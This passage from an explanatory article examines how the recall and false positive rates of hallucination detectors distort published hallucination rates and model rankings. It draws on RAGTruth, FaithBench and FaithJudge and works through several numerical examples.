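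These rates differ from the share of summaries in which a person would find a hallucination. The 2023 ranking and RAGTruth cover the same six models, or close versions of them. RAGTruth's annotators found far more hallucinations in news summaries than HHEM-1.0 had flagged, possibly because HHEM-1.0 missed most of them. HHEM-1.0's published precision and recall on RAGTruth's test summaries imply that it flagged 9.3% of the hallucinated summaries and 2.6% of the faithful ones. The third column below applies those two rates to the annotators' figures.

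| Generator | Hallucinated, RAGTruth annotators | Share HHEM-1.0 would be expected to flag | Rate on the 2023 leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 7.8% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 22.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 31.3% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 46.0% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.4% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

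The expected figures are close to the published ones, though some of the match must be luck because the leaderboard used different articles and a different prompt. Its articles were shorter, with a median of about 217 words, so HHEM-1.0 probably missed less there and the models probably hallucinated less. Still, the calculation shows that a published rate of 3% is compatible with a true rate more than twice as high. The leaderboard separated the OpenAI models from Llama 2, and Llama 2 from Mistral, as the annotators did, because those gaps were large.

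### Ranking models that rarely hallucinate

When true rates are only a few per cent, the detector's own mistakes can outweigh the differences between models. If a model hallucinates in a share π of its summaries, and the detector has recall r and false positive rate f, the leaderboard will report

reported rate = rπ + f(1 − π).

Take a detector with a recall of 32% and a false positive rate of 3%, about what HHEM-2.1-Open achieved on RAGTruth's summaries. Two invented models each write 1,000 summaries:

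| | Hallucinated | Caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 6.4 | 29.4 | 3.6% |
| Model B | 40 | 12.8 | 28.8 | 4.2% |

Model B hallucinates twice as often as model A, but its reported hallucination rate is only about a sixth higher, and most of the flags for both models are false alarms. With 1,000 summaries from each model, the two would be ranked in the wrong order by chance about a quarter of the time.

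Testing on more articles reduces that risk, but it doesn't help if the detector's false positive rate differs between models. Suppose model A rewords its sources freely and the detector wrongly flags 4% of its faithful summaries, while model B copies more and has only 2% wrongly flagged. The reported rates become 4.6% for A and 3.2% for B, so B ranks first even though it is the worse model, and a larger test would only make this wrong order more certain. Such a difference is plausible. Tang and colleagues found that every detector with a threshold needed a lower one for summaries of BBC articles than for those of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They attribute this to BBC summaries rewording the source more, which lowers the scores of even faithful summaries.

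In principle, anyone who knows r and f can undo the distortion:

π = (reported rate − f) / (r − f).

For model A in the table, this gives (3.58 − 3) / (32 − 3), or 2%. Using 2% for f instead of the true 3% would raise the estimate to 5.3%. Measuring a false positive rate of 3% to within half a point takes about 4,500 hand-checked faithful summaries from each model. Anyone with that many hand labels would have little need for the detector, because they could see from the labels alone that one model hallucinates twice as often as the other.

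Tamber and colleagues, most of whom work at Vectara, compared the leaderboard's ranking of the ten models in FaithBench with a ranking based on human labels. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 16 of the 45 pairs of models, while a random ranking would disagree on 22.5 on average. This is a hard test for HHEM, because FaithBench uses articles on which HHEM disagreed with other detectors, but the result suggests that the leaderboard's finer distinctions were unreliable.

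The proposed remedy, FaithJudge, is a language model prompted with other summaries of the same article and the hallucinations that people marked in them. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%, from 68.8% for the best prompt without such examples. The number of inversions fell to six. FaithJudge needs annotated summaries of every article it uses, so it can rank new models on a fixed set of articles but can't check a summary of a new document.

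Even with these examples, the measured rate depends heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three language models judge the same 511 responses by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 29 as hallucinated, o3-mini itself counted 64, and Llama 4 Maverick counted 94, which gives rates from 6% to 18%. The ranking of the three models was fairly stable across judges. All three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last, but they disagreed about which of the other two was best.

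### Are newer errors harder to detect?

Better language models may make subtler errors, which detectors validated on older models will miss. The drop on CNN and Daily Mail summaries fits this explanation, as does the result on RAGTruth, where a detector that Niu and colleagues trained found evident hallucinations more reliably than subtle ones. Several other things also change when researchers move to newer generators, and each can lower a detector's score.

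Newer models may hallucinate less often, which lowers a detector's precision and F1 but not its balanced accuracy, provided the labels are correct. If some labels are wrong, rarer hallucinations can lower balanced accuracy too. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 3% of faithful outputs as hallucinated and make no other mistakes. A perfect detector would get a measured balanced accuracy of about 98% if 40% of outputs were hallucinated, but only about 70% if 2% were, because most of the outputs marked as hallucinated would then be faithful. Labels may also become less reliable as hallucinations become subtler. Tamber and colleagues noticed some mistaken annotations in FaithBench, and its annotators agreed poorly on the benign and questionable cases.

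The selection of hard cases explains an unknown part of the low scores on FaithBench, and the length of summaries explains part of the drop on RAGTruth. The two strongest detectors in that comparison, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4o, did about as well on RAGTruth's summaries as on AggreFact's. If the errors of 2023 models were harder to detect, these two should have lost accuracy as well. More likely, the other detectors were poorly suited to longer summaries or overfitted to older kinds of error.

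This evidence is inconclusive for the best generators, because RAGTruth contains few of their errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote only 128 of its 1,686 hallucinated news summaries, so a detector could miss all of these and lose less than eight points of recall. Sinha's comparison of swapped answers with errors written by language models is also inconclusive here, because it varies how the errors arose, not how capable the generator was.

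A better test would give old and new models the same sources, have the same annotators label all the responses without knowing which model wrote them, and report AUROC separately for each generator. RAGTruth comes close to this design, but its newest generators date from 2023. Sinha found similar false positive rates for its three families of models, but this is weak evidence because a detector that flags nearly every faithful output leaves little room for the rates to differ.

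No known 2026 study runs a test of this kind. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a new detector but still evaluates it on RAGTruth. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tests recent language models as detectors and finds that most are right only 50% to 70% of the time on its Chinese and English datasets. It does not test entailment models, and part of it concerns factual errors that a judge can recognise from its own knowledge, without a source.

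A developer who switches to a newer generator can't assume that the detector's old recall still holds, and rechecking it takes more work as the generator improves because hallucinations become rarer. If 2% of outputs are hallucinated, the developer has to check about 3,000 by hand to find 60 hallucinated ones, compared with 200 at a rate of 30%. Checking only the outputs with low support scores would be quicker, but it would leave out the hallucinations that the detector misses, which the developer needs to count.
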